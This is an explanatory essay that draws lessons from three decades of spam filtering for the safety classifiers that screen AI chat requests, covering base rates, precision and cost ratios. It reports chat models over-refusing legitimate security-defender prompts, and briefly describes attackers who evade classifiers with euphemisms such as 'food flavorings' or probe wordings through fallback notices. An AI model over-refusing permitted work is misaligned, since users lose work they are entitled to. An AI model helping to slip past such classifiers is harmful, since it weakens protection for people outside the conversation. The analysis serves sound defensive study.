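# What Spam Filtering Teaches About Safety Classifiers in AI Chat

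## What spam filters and chat safety classifiers have to decide

A safety classifier is an automatic system, separate from an AI chat model, that decides whether a user's request or the model's answer may pass. Companies that offer chat models run such classifiers to keep people from getting help with, say, malware or biological weapons. Email providers began using machines to make a similar decision in the 1990s, when unsolicited bulk mail started to fill inboxes. Spam filters and safety classifiers both process text from strangers, have to work fast, and sometimes block people who have done nothing wrong. Spam filtering has about three decades of measurements and failures behind it, and much of the arithmetic carries over to chat, although the way users correct a mail filter mostly does not.

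### From a score to an action

Cormack's survey *Email Spam Filtering* (2008) describes how spam filters usually work. A filter examines one message at a time, using the text, the header (which records details such as the sender) and outside information such as blacklists of known spam sources or reports from other users. Most filters combine this information into a score for how likely the message is to be spam, then compare the score with a threshold. Messages that score below the threshold go to the inbox, while those above it go to a junk folder or are rejected or discarded by the mail server.

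Chat services have a different set of actions. The AI company Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to its Fable models, the most capable Claude chat models on general release. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Fable answers if no classifier fires, and a less capable Claude model usually answers if one does. Anthropic calls this a fallback, and it covers offensive cybersecurity, much of the biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses, and a narrow range of work on building large language models. Attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning get no answer from any model. The chat model can also decline a request itself, which Anthropic counts separately from a classifier block.

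The harm from a wrong block depends heavily on what happens to the blocked message. Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, noted that a filter that deletes mail can destroy an important message without a trace, while one that moves mail to a low-priority folder does much less harm. Early researchers built this into their tests as a ratio, λ, the number of missed spam messages they judged as bad as one lost good message. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* set λ to 999 for deleted mail. Fallback is roughly the chat counterpart of the low-priority folder, because the user still gets an answer, though perhaps not one good enough for the job.

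### Counting the errors

A false positive is a legitimate message or request that the system wrongly blocks. A false negative is a harmful or unwanted one that it wrongly lets through. The rates that people build on these errors are easy to mix up, because they divide by different totals:

- The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate items that the system blocks.
- Recall is the share of harmful or unwanted items that it catches.
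- Precision is the share of blocked items that deserved it.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful or unwanted.

Even specialists use the term "false positive" in different ways. In *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks*, Bursztein (2018) uses it for a hacker who gets in when a classifier decides whether to give a locked-out person their account back. For Gmail's spam filter, he uses the term in the ordinary way.

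Lowering the threshold for flagging a message raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so somebody has to choose a balance between them. Gmail's engineers reasoned that users would rather delete an occasional spam message than miss an important email. Bursztein reports a resulting false-positive rate of 0.05%, while 0.1% of spam reaches the inbox. Cormack warns against reading too much into such percentages, since they count all errors equally. A traveller will notice a missing electronic ticket and look for it, but failing to see a spouse's message to come home right away may do harm before anyone thinks to check the junk folder.

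### One million requests

Suppose a chat service receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 (an invented figure) are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall catches 95 of them. If its false-positive rate is 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 of the 999,900 harmless requests, so 95 of its about 595 blocks are correct, a precision of 16%. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it wrongly blocks about 3,800 requests, and precision falls to 2.4%.

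The general formula is a form of Bayes' theorem:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When harm is rare, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Even perfect recall would raise precision only from 16% to 17%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the service would need a false-positive rate just under 0.01%, or about one harmless request in 10,500.

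Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked out the same problem for systems that monitor computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of which came from intruders. If a detector caught all 20 and raised a false alarm on one innocent record in 100,000, about two thirds of its alarms would be real. With one false alarm per 1,000 innocent records, only about 2% would be. Axelsson expected that the security officer would soon learn to ignore the alarms. In chat, no officer reviews an alarm before the block takes effect, so false alarms affect users directly.

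Email is different because spam is common. The security company Kaspersky (2026) put spam at 44.99% of global email traffic in 2025. The table combines that share with Gmail's error rates from 2018. The sources and years differ, but the figures are good enough for a comparison.

| Per 1,000,000 items | Bad items | False-positive rate | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
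| Chat, invented base rate | 100 | 0.05% | 95 | about 500 | 16% |
| Chat, invented base rate | 100 | 0.38% | 95 | about 3,800 | 2.4% |
| Email, Kaspersky's spam share | 449,900 | 0.05% | about 449,450 | about 275 | 99.9% |

The first and last rows have the same false-positive rate, but a mail provider can say that nearly everything in its junk folder is spam, while a chat provider can't say that nearly everything it flags is harmful. This difference holds even if spam is much less common than assumed. Fawcett cites research datasets in which spam made up from 16.6% to 88.2% of messages, and even at 16.6%, Gmail's error rates would give a precision above 99%.

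For chat, precision depends heavily on the invented number of harmful requests. With 1,000 harmful requests in the million instead of 100, precision at the lower false-positive rate would be 66%, and with 10 it would be 2%. The number of wrong blocks would stay at about 500 in each case, so it is more reliable than precision when the base rate is unknown. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the source of the two false-positive rates, reports them as shares of all live requests refused, rightly or wrongly, so the true false-positive rates are probably somewhat lower.

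A classifier with low precision may still be worth running, depending on the harm it prevents. In the first row, the classifier blocks about five harmless requests for every harmful one it catches. That error rate would be absurd for filtering advertisements, but it might be well worth accepting for requests about biological weapons.

### What the classifier can see

Someone cleaning an infected computer and someone writing malware could type the same request to explain how a piece of malware stays on a computer after a restart. A classifier given only the wording of the request cannot distinguish them. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from the company Astroware AI, describes a classifier in this position, which judges the prompt before the chat model has produced anything.

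A classifier that sees both the request and the answer can tell removal instructions from working attack code. It can also catch answers that look harmless by themselves. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who got a model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings". This substitution is much easier to spot alongside the request that set it up.

Earlier turns in a chat provide more context. The user may have pasted in logs from a company under attack, or may have spent the previous hour asking for help with a break-in. But checking more text also creates more chances for a false positive. Anthropic's classifiers cover memory, files and web search results as well as the latest message, so a user can lose access to Fable because of text they never typed. If the user then switches back to Fable, the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the same classifier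 again.

The remaining source of information is the account behind the request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as one way to reduce wrong blocks, and describes programs that let organizations with legitimate security or life-science work apply for looser restrictions. A verified account provides evidence that a statement in the prompt doesn't, since anyone can type that they are authorized.

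There is some evidence that such sentences backfire. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Models refused 21.8% of prompts that included a statement such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defending side), compared with 11.6% of prompts without one. The prompts with these statements might have involved more sensitive tasks, so the researchers rewrote them without the statements, and refusals fell to 13.7%. They suggest that the models had learned to associate claims of permission with attackers, who often make them. The study tested three chat models from 2024, not separate classifiers, so its percentages don't apply to the classifiers of 2026.

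### How a neural network ends up judging by topic

A lexical classifier judges text by the words or topic present, whatever they are used for. A keyword list is the obvious example, but a modern neural network can behave the same way if it learned from its training examples to treat a topic as dangerous in itself. *HaloGuard 1.0* explains that a network can score well by learning only the topic if every training prompt that mentions chlorine gas or suicide is labeled "unsafe". Such a network will flag most of the harmful prompts, but also harmless ones from teachers, journalists and people looking for support.

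Astroware's developers had this problem in an early design, when they translated only the harmful examples into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm, and it flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. To correct this, they included matching harmful and harmless examples across both languages and topics. For instance, the training data has prompts about committing arson and prompts about investigating it, both of which mention accelerants and pour patterns.

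Other current classifiers show traces of the problem. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its classifier flagged harmless figurative uses of phrases like "burn it down". *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) compared several classifiers on harmless prompts seeded with words typical of attacks on AI systems. Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of prompts with three, though the test sets were small (the percentages work out to 2 and 12 prompts out of 113). Some classifiers, including ShieldGemma, flagged none. Their results are encouraging, but a classifier that never flagged anything would do equally well on a test made only of harmless prompts.

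A prompt's overall meaning can trigger a refusal even when no particular word does. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused prompts with terms like "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as prompts without them. But predicting refusals from those terms and the claims of permission worked little better than chance, scoring 0.572 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions from a numerical representation of each prompt's whole meaning scored 0.827. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that are close in meaning to attacks, which include much of a defender's ordinary work, so deleting a few words from a list wouldn't fix the problem.

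Developers can also choose to block by topic. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company later rewrote the rules behind the classifier's training data to exempt harmless uses, then retrained the classifier.

### Who gets blocked, and who can correct the mistake

A mail filter works for the recipient, who can check its decisions. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* describes a Spam folder, a warning on each message that explains why it is there, a "Not spam" button for good mail, and a "Report spam" button for bad mail that got through. Each click gives the provider a label from someone with no reason to side with the sender. Because spammers send in bulk, one person's report can help protect everyone else who receives the same message.

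The labels are incomplete and sometimes wrong. Cormack notes that people read their junk folders irregularly or never, and Google deletes messages marked as spam after 30 days. Sculley (2007) found that when nobody checks the blocked mail, the one-sided feedback can severely impair some standard learning methods. Cormack also cites a study in which Hotmail users mislabeled about 3% of their own messages.

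Chat has no equivalent of the email recipient, who can judge, if imperfectly, whether a message was spam. A chat classifier blocks the person who made the request, mainly to protect people outside the conversation. The blocked user can edit the message, try again or send feedback, and often knows the request was harmless, but an attacker would send the same complaint. Missed harm is even harder to learn about, because a user who has just received dangerous help has good reason to keep quiet, whereas someone who receives spam is annoyed and can easily report it.

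Developers therefore have to get most of their labels from sources other than the people affected. Astroware generated most of its training examples from written rules, more than 1.2 million records in all. *GLiGuard* attributes a substantial share of its classifier's apparent errors to test labels that were ambiguous or arguably wrong. That explanation is convenient for the classifier's developers, but it is plausible because the right answer often depends on facts about the user that the prompt doesn't contain.

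The difference also affects who can set the threshold. Some mail filters let users adjust it, which is reasonable when the user suffers most of the harm from either error. A chat provider can't offer the same control to someone who might be the attacker.

Blocking a message can also help an attacker learn what gets through. A spammer may never find out that a message went to a junk folder, but Anthropic tells the user whenever a fallback occurs. Honest users need that notice, but attackers can use it to test different wordings. Partly for this reason, Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers stop before any answer appears, in categories where it reports its lowest false-positive rates. The charge also applies to harmless requests stopped by mistake, such as a biologist's question.

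## Keyword lists, learned word probabilities and the cost of a lost message, 1996–2003

The first widely used filters relied on lists of forbidden words written by hand. They were the crudest kind of lexical classifier, because a single word, or even part of one, could decide how a message was classified. From 1998 onward, researchers and programmers began replacing the lists with probabilities that software calculated from sorted mail. They also worked out how to tell whether a filter did more good than harm. Some filters that caught most spam were worse than no filter if losing a good message was harmful enough.

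### Words inside words

When the online service AOL entered the UK market in 1996, people from the English town of Scunthorpe couldn't register because AOL's software rejected the town's name, whose second to fifth letters spell an obscenity (Smith, 2016, *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*). Customer support told one user that, for AOL's purposes, his town was now called "Sconthorpe". A spokeswoman told the local newspaper, "We have renamed the town in order not to cause offense," and said technicians were working to remove the block. RISKS Digest (1996), an online forum about the dangers of computer systems, carried the story that April, and this kind of error became known as the Scunthorpe problem.

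Keyword filters can block innocent text when they search for a string of letters without checking where words begin and end. This caused trouble for Middlesex County in New Jersey, whose name contains "sex", and for messages about socialism, which contains the name of the drug Cialis. In 2004, Google's SafeSearch hid the website of the Sussex Archaeological Society. Google's Matt Cutts defended the filter's caution on the grounds that people who opted in to SafeSearch mostly accepted it, which was a fair point about searchers, though the society itself had not opted in.

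A filter that matches only whole words avoids most of these mistakes, but companies were slow to fix them. Smith reports that as late as 2016, Facebook let a band post about its Scunthorpe show but wouldn't let it pay to promote the post.

Whole-word matching still fails when a message uses a listed word innocently. According to Hansard (2003), the official record of the UK Parliament, a filter introduced on January 13, 2003 allowed a few mild expletives and blocked only incoming emails with a high proportion of the worst obscenities. Legislators dealing with the Sexual Offences Bill had good reason to receive emails about it, but the filter stopped seven legitimate ones, as a member of the House of Commons Commission acknowledged in a later answer in Hansard (2003).

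### Fifty-eight patterns

MCPmag's *Understanding Bayesian Analysis* (2003) describes early spam filters that looked for advertising words like "Viagra" and "unsubscribe" on the theory that only spam contained them. But legitimate mail sometimes contained them too, and spammers soon learned to misspell them.

Microsoft's Outlook 2000, a widely used mail program, came with 58 such patterns. One flagged any message whose body contained ",000", "!!" and "$". Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Comparison of Naive Bayesian and Keyword-Based Anti-Spam Filtering*, tested the patterns on 481 spam messages and 618 legitimate ones from the first author's mail. They assumed that users would add regular correspondents to an address book and let their mail skip the filter, so they kept only the first five messages from each sender. This made the test harder because it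 removed most of the easy mail from friends and colleagues.

A version of the patterns that ignored capitalization caught 255 of the spam messages, a recall of 53.01%, and wrongly blocked 13 of the 618 legitimate ones. Its precision was 95.15%, but its false-positive rate of 2.1% was about forty times the rate Gmail reported in 2018. The original, case-sensitive version had about the same precision but caught only 39.29% of the spam.

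Precision looked good partly because 44% of the test mail was spam. In *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues ran the same patterns on a collection in which only 16.6% of messages were spam and the rest came from a mailing list for linguists. The false-positive rate fell to about 1.5%, but precision also fell, to 87.93%, because spam was rarer.

Hand-written rules also took a lot of work. The programmer Paul Graham spent about six months writing them before he gave up (Graham 2002, *A Plan for Spam*). Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam, with 1.2% false positives. But the last few percent were very hard to recognize, and each time he made the rules stricter, he lost more good mail.

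### Learning the words from sorted mail

Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998), in *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, proposed letting software find the telling words. Their method, naive Bayes, starts with mail that a person has already sorted into spam and legitimate messages. For each word, the software counts what share of the spam contains it and what share of the legitimate mail does. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a new message is spam. If the message contains words w₁ to wₙ, the formula is:

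P(spam | words) = S ÷ (S + L)

S = P(spam) × P(w₁ | spam) × … × P(wₙ | spam)

L = P(legitimate) × P(w₁ | legitimate) × … × P(wₙ | legitimate)

Here P(spam) is the share of spam in the sorted mail, and P(w₁ | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the first word. (The researchers' version also counts the absence of a word as evidence, in the same way.)

Multiplying the word probabilities is correct only if words occur independently of each other within each kind of mail. The method is called naive because it assumes this, even though words like "click" and "here" tend to appear together. Avoiding the assumption would require measuring how often every combination of words occurs, and no mailbox contains enough mail for that. The filter is overconfident because it counts related words as separate evidence. Sahami and colleagues didn't believe their probabilities were very accurate,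 but they found them good enough for sorting.

The idea reached a much wider audience with Graham's essay, and MCPmag dates a dramatic change in spam fighting to its publication in August 2002. Graham started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones, and included the headers and formatting code as well as the visible text. He gave each word a spam probability:

p = s ÷ (s + 2g)

In this formula, s is the number of times the word occurs in spam, divided by the number of spam messages, and g is the same figure for legitimate mail. The formula doubles g to protect legitimate mail, so a word that is equally common in both kinds gets a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2 and counts slightly toward the message being legitimate. Graham limited the values to between 0.01 and 0.99, ignored very rare words, and gave previously unseen words 0.4, which also leans slightly toward legitimate.

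For each new message, the filter picks the fifteen words whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5, in either direction, and combines them. Graham left out the overall share of spam because it changed from hour to hour in his mail, which reduces the formula to this:

P(spam) = product of all p ÷ (product of all p + product of all (1 − p))

In his mail, "sex" had a spam probability of 0.97 and "sexy" 0.99. For a message with only these two words, the first product is 0.97 × 0.99 = 0.9603 and the second is 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.0003. Dividing the first product by the sum of the two gives a spam probability of 99.97%. If the message also contains two words with a probability of 0.01 each, such as "continuation" and "describe", which were typical of his legitimate mail, the products become 0.000096 and 0.000294, and the spam probability drops to about 25%. A keyword list would have blocked both messages.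 The learned filter also looks only at words, but innocent words can outweigh suspicious ones.

The software also found clues that nobody would have put on a list. The code "ff0000", which makes text bright red, was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The word "describe" never appeared in 4,000 spam messages.

Graham wanted every user to have a separate filter, trained through two delete buttons, one for ordinary mail and one for spam. His own mail often mentioned the programming language Lisp, and no spammer had ever mentioned it to him, so the word worked almost like a password. Other users' filters would learn different words, so spammers couldn't test a message against one filter and expect it to pass the rest.

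Graham's results are impressive, but they come from one programmer's mailbox. In 2002 he reported missing fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000, with no false positives. *Better Bayesian Filtering* (Graham, 2003) describes a later month in which an improved filter missed 4 of about 1,750 spam messages and blocked three legitimate ones. By then it had blocked five of about 7,740 legitimate messages in total, or 0.06%. He warned that this rate couldn't be trusted, because the sample was small and he expected to fix some of the causes. He had also left some debatable cases out of the count, including two messages sent to him through a mistyped address.

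One of the five mistakes came directly from an improvement. The new version counted the capitalized and lowercase forms of a word separately, which helped it recognize spam, since "FREE" in a subject line is much more suspicious than "free" in a paragraph. But when someone in Egypt wrote to Graham entirely in capitals, the filter mistook the message for a Nigerian scam and blocked it, which the older version wouldn't have done.

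### More than words

Sahami and colleagues had already tried giving their filter other evidence, first about 35 phrases, such as "be over 21", and then about 20 features that mostly had nothing to do with wording. These features included whether a message came from a university address, arrived at night, had an attachment, or went through a mailing list. The team thought up most of these features in one short meeting.

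The researchers trained the filter on older messages and tested it on 251 newer ones. With words alone, precision was 97.1%. Adding phrases raised it to 97.6%, and adding the other features raised it to 100%, while recall rose from 94.3% to 98.3%. These percentages imply that only about 76 of the test messages were legitimate, and that the filter blocked five of them using words alone, four with phrases, and none with all the features. So a precision of 97.1% came with a false-positive rate of almost 7%.

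The test was also too easy because its legitimate messages were all ones that users had chosen to keep, while real mail includes many that people read once and delete. The researchers therefore trained the full filter on all 2,593 messages one user had received in a year and tested it on the 222 that arrived the following week. It caught 36 of 45 spam messages, a recall of 80%, and blocked three of 177 legitimate ones, giving a precision of 92.3%.

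Two of the three wrongly blocked messages were news stories about hype in the search engine industry. The third was spam that someone had forwarded with the comment "Check out this spam...". The researchers argued that the user had lost nothing important and that the filter was ready for practical use. They may have been right about that user, but the forwarded message shows a weakness that matters more in chat. Its text was almost entirely spam, and only the opening comment showed that the sender was quoting it. An analyst who pastes malware into a chat and asks what it does creates the same problem for a classifier that relies on the words in a message.

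### When a filter is worse than none

A probability still has to be turned into a decision, and the cost ratio λ determines where to draw the line. Suppose that a message has probability p of being spam. Letting it through has an expected cost of p, counted in missed spam messages. Blocking it has an expected cost of λ × (1 − p), since 1 − p is the chance that the message is good. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

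p > λ × (1 − p), or, rearranged, p > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

If both errors are equally bad, λ is 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A λ of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9, and a λ of 999 gives 0.999, the value that Sahami and colleagues used. Graham set his threshold at 0.9, which fits his view that, for most users, losing a legitimate email is "an order of magnitude worse" than receiving spam. The exact value hardly mattered for his filter, because it assigned few messages a probability near the middle.

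The rule needs a probability, and hand-written filters don't provide one. Outlook's patterns gave a yes or no, so they blocked the same messages whatever λ was. SpamAssassin, another popular filter, added up points for suspicious features, but as Graham complained, nobody knew what a given number of points meant. Its developers did care about lost mail. SpamAssassin's *Accuracy and False Positives*, a slide from a talk, criticizes the many systems that didn't account for how many legitimate messages they caught.

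To compare a filter with having no filter, Androutsopoulos and colleagues defined the total cost ratio:

total cost ratio = number of spam messages ÷ (λ × wrong blocks + missed spam)

The number on top is the cost of having no filter, when the user deletes every spam message by hand. The number below is the cost of the errors that remain with the filter. A ratio above 1 means that the filter helps, and a ratio below 1 means that the user would be better off without it. The Outlook patterns, with 13 wrong blocks and 226 misses, come out as follows:

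- At λ = 1, 481 ÷ (13 + 226) = 2.0.
- At λ = 9, 481 ÷ (117 + 226) = 1.4.
- At λ = 999, 481 ÷ (12,987 + 226) = 0.04.

Naive Bayes did much better on the same mail, with best scores of 4.95 at λ = 1 and 2.83 at λ = 9. At λ = 999 it scored only 0.15, even though it blocked only about three of the 618 legitimate messages. With λ that high, a filter that caught all 481 spam messages but blocked one legitimate message would score 0.48.

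The ratio is above 1 only if the filter catches more than λ spam messages for each good one it blocks, which means that precision must be above λ ÷ (1 + λ). At λ = 9, precision must be above 90%. On the linguists' mailing list, the version of the Outlook patterns that did best at this λ had a precision of 88.32% and a ratio of 0.93. The same patterns were worth using in the other mailbox but not on this list, mainly because the list had less spam.

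The table applies the ratio to the Outlook test and to the two sets of results on real mail.

| Filter and test | Spam received | Wrong blocks | Missed spam | Spam caught per wrong block | Ratio at λ = 1 | Ratio at λ = 9 | Ratio at λ = 999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook patterns, personal mail | 481 | 13 | 226 | 20 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.04 |
| Sahami and colleagues, one week | 45 | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0.01 |
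| Graham, one month | about 1,750 | 3 | 4 | 582 | 250 | 56 | 0.58 |

Even Graham's filter falls below 1 in the last column. But two of his three false positives that month were company newsletters he had never asked for. If only the email from Egypt counts as a loss, the ratio at λ = 999 rises to about 1.7. The formula gives every lost message the same weight, so whether a very good filter scores above 1 can depend on how two newsletters are counted. In chat, the importance of a miss varies at least as much, since some missed requests would do little harm and others could be catastrophic.

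A high λ is also hard to test. In *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering*, which used the linguists' list, naive Bayes scored 2.86 at λ = 999 because it blocked about 306 messages without a mistake. This happened only when the filter used exactly 300 words, and the researchers doubted that anyone could find the right number in practice. Even with no mistakes in 306 blocked messages, the usual statistical rule of thumb is that up to about 1% of the filter's blocks could be wrong, while λ = 999 allows only 0.1%. A test of this size can't show that a filter is safe enough to delete mail, though it can show that one is unsafe.

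The break-even rule also applies to chat. At its lower false-positive rate, the invented chat service blocked about five harmless requests for every harmful one it caught, so its classifier is worth running only if missing one harmful request is worse than wrongly blocking about five harmless ones.

### Safety nets

The λ of 999 is for a filter that deletes the messages it blocks. Androutsopoulos and colleagues concluded that neither of their filters was good enough for that. They suggested that the filter instead return a blocked message to its sender with an apology and a request to send it again to a private, unfiltered address. The sender would also have to answer a changing riddle, such as naming the capital of France, so that automatic replies would not get through.

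With this arrangement, a sender whose message is wrongly blocked loses a minute or two, but the message still arrives. The researchers considered a λ of 9 reasonable here, because resending a message is more work than deleting a piece of spam. λ could even be 1 if the recipient didn't care about the sender's extra work.

The UK Parliament's obscenity filter notified the sender of each blocked email, who could ask the recipient to have it released. According to Hansard, the filter blocked 3,465 of 555,000 emails in its first three weeks, and the helpdesk received only 29 requests to unblock one. Based on those requests, the official answer put the rate of incorrectly delayed emails at about one in 20,000. The true rate was probably higher, because the requests include only cases in which the sender read the notice and contacted the recipient, who then contacted the helpdesk, and some people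 with a legitimate message will have given up.

A junk folder also lets users recover good messages that were filtered by mistake, but it works less well as the filter improves. Graham pointed out that when nearly everything in the folder is spam, users stop looking through it and are less likely to find a good message. A filter with higher precision makes fewer mistakes, but each one may do more harm, so λ is not really fixed.

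The riddle is harder to apply to chat. It works against spammers because they send thousands of messages and don't have time to answer thousands of riddles by hand, while an honest sender has to answer only one. Someone who wants dangerous help from a chat model may need only one good answer, and will willingly spend a few minutes on an extra step. A chat system has to make blocks less harmful to honest users without relying on attackers being short of time, which it can do by falling back to a weaker model.

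### Training for few wrong blocks

Most developers trained their filters to make as few errors as possible overall and then raised the threshold until they lost little good mail. Yih, Goodman and Hulten, in *Learning at Low False Positive Rates* (2006), showed that a filter does better if the training itself takes into account the harm of blocking good mail. They trained on 765,000 messages that Hotmail users had labeled and tested on 150,000 later ones.

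Their simpler method was to count every good message ten times during training. Besides moving the threshold, this changes how much the filter learns from rare words, although an earlier researcher had argued that it would make little difference for naive Bayes. Suppose one of ten good messages contains a certain word. Filters usually add 1 to each count so that an unseen word doesn't get a probability of zero. The word's share of good mail is then 2/11, twice the 1/11 for an unseen word. If each good message counts ten times, the shares are 11/101 and 1/101, so the word's share is eleven times that of an unseen one. A single good message therefore does much more to protect later messages that resemble it.

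The second method trains two filters in sequence. The first learns from all the mail and identifies the messages that look clearly good. These include the easy legitimate mail and the best-disguised spam, which a cautious filter would let through anyway. The second filter trains only on the remaining mail, so it has to learn the difference between spam and good mail that looks like spam. In use, the first filter passes the clearly good-looking mail and the second classifies the rest. Words like "unsubscribe" and "click" counted for less in the second filter, presumably because legitimate newsletters contain them too.

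At the same false-positive rate, the two methods together reduced missed spam by up to 40% for naive Bayes and by up to 20% for logistic regression, a stronger method that learns a weight for each word. The reported false-positive rates ran from about 2% to 14%, far above what a mail provider would accept, partly because Yih and colleagues tested only one component of Hotmail's system. They found that most apparent false positives at rates of 3% or below were mistakes in the users' labels. Their results therefore can't show how much the methods would help at a rate like 0.05%, where labeling errors would far outnumber the filter's own errors.

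The second method resembles Astroware's pairing of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. In both, the classifier learns most from harmless examples that look harmful. Adding more harmless examples that are easy to classify would do little for the people it wrongly blocks.

### Why word filters worked on spam

Detecting spam by its words is somewhat odd. Androutsopoulos and colleagues remarked that mailing a message blindly to large numbers of people is what makes it spam, so any ordinary message can become spam. Graham similarly defined spam as unsolicited automated email. If a neighbor heard that Graham wanted an old Raleigh bicycle and emailed to offer him one, the message would be commercial and unsolicited, but he would be delighted to get it.

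Word filters worked anyway because most bulk mail advertised things that rarely came up in ordinary correspondence, and spammers couldn't easily avoid mentioning what they were selling. Graham estimated that spam drew no more than 15 replies per million messages, and thought that even those depended on an exciting sales pitch. A spammer who wrote only "Thought you should check out the following" and a link might get past the filter, but would attract fewer customers.

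The method worked worst when spam was about the same subjects as the recipient's ordinary mail. Offers of contract programming from companies in Bulgaria and elsewhere got through Graham's filter because they used the same words as his real mail. The error rate also depended on the legitimate mail. The two test collections each had 481 spam messages, and with the same settings naive Bayes wrongly blocked about 0.2% of the messages from the linguists' list and about 1.1% of the personal mail. Some of that gap may exist because messages from regular correspondents had been removed from the personal mail, but linguistics is probably also easier to tell apart from advertising than a person's whole inbox is.

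As with spam, the words of a dangerous chat request may not show what makes it objectionable. A word filter could still work if the words correlate with the user's intent, as they did for spam, but the correlation is probably weaker in chat. Spammers needed words that would attract customers, whereas an attacker only needs the chat model to understand the request, which it can do in many different wordings. This makes suspicious words much easier for an attacker to avoid than they were for a spammer.

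The answer also depends on which harmless requests are used for comparison. Questions about pathogens or software exploits stand out clearly among recipes, homework and holiday plans, so a lexical classifier would score well there. The same questions would look ordinary among those asked by microbiologists, or by the student defenders in Campbell and colleagues' data. A classifier tested on general chat traffic therefore has an advantage like the one spam filters had on the linguists' list. A more useful test would compare dangerous requests with harmless ones from people who work in the same field. The overlap probably also varies by topic. It may be smaller for the details of making a nerve agent than for software security, where attackers and defenders study the same flaws.

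Graham dealt with words that appear in both spam and legitimate mail by giving each user a personal filter. A chat service can't do the same, because an attacker would train their own filter to pass everything.

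## How spammers changed their messages and how filters answered

In 2002, Graham compared most anti-spam techniques to pesticides that only breed resistant bugs. He was more hopeful about filters that learn, because they "evolve with the spam". Whenever users delete a new kind of spam, the filter starts counting its words against later messages. He was largely right about altered spellings, but padding spam with harmless words was harder to stop. The best answer to padding was frequent retraining, which gave attackers a way to make filters block legitimate mail.

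### Altered spellings and pictures

Computerworld's *Uh-oh* reports a conference talk by John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile. He said spammers were writing "V1agra" or "V i a g r a", which people read easily but simple word-blocking software might miss. A learning filter soon treats such a spelling as stronger evidence of spam than the correct one, because honest mail sometimes mentions Viagra but hardly anyone writes "V1agra" to a friend.

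In January 2003, Graham reported that spammers were aggressively misspelling words and breaking them up, but that his filter still had no trouble catching their messages. Wittel and Wu similarly found in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) that tricks such as letter substitution and random text had "yet to work strongly" against statistical filters.

This defense works only once the filter has seen the spelling. Graham's filter scored unknown words as slightly innocent, so a spammer who invented a new spelling for every mailing could keep that word from counting against the message, though the headers and the rest of the text would still count. As a fallback, Graham planned to strip out spaces and punctuation and use a dictionary to search for hidden words. He expected this to be difficult because spammers also added and dropped letters.

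Spammers can hide a sales pitch from a word filter by putting it inside a picture, but the filter can still use the headers, web addresses and formatting code. In one spam message that Graham analysed, "jpg", a common ending for picture files, had a spam probability of 0.99. That was fine for his own mailbox, but a shared filter that used the same probability would tend to mistake people's emailed photographs for spam.

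### A game between spammer and filter

A spammer who pads a message leaves the sales pitch alone and adds words typical of legitimate mail. Graham warned early on that a filter that counted every word would be easy to fool with a big block of random text, whereas his own used only the fifteen most telling words. But he noted that spammers hadn't yet made a serious effort to fool statistical filters.

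*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) treated the contest between spammer and filter as a game in which both sides score points. The filter gained 1 point for each correct decision and lost 1 for each spam message it missed. It lost 10, 100 or 1,000 points, depending on the test, for each legitimate message it blocked. The spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through but lost points for every change, for example 1 point per added word.

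The game starts with a naive Bayes filter trained on mail that nobody has tampered with. The scores set its threshold, as λ did in the earlier tests. If the penalty for a wrong block is 10 points, blocking a legitimate message scores 11 points less than passing it, and missing a spam message scores 2 points less than blocking it. The filter therefore blocks a message only if it is more than 11 ÷ 2 = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as legitimate.

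Dalvi and colleagues assumed that the spammer, who moves next, knows the filter completely and finds the changes that get each blocked message through with the smallest loss of points. If those changes would lose more than the 20 points gained by getting through, the spammer leaves the message as it is.

The filter then recalculates its probabilities on the assumption that the spammer has done exactly this. For a message x′, it uses:

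P(receiving x′ | spam) = sum of P(x | spam) over every original message x that the spammer would send as x′

Suppose a filter's training mail includes 450 messages with a certain sales pitch, 440 of them spam. It also includes 14 messages with the same pitch plus the words "attached" and "Thursday", 11 of them spam. The plain pitch is 44 times as likely to be spam as legitimate, so the filter blocks it. The version with the extra words is only 3.7 times as likely to be spam, so it gets through. The spammer loses 2 points for adding the two words and gains 20 for getting a message through, so the spammer adds them to all 440 spam messages.

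| Message | Legitimate | Spam before padding | Spam after padding | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects padding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch only | 10 | 440 | 0 | Blocks | Passes |
| Pitch plus two words | 3 | 11 | 451 | Passes | Blocks |

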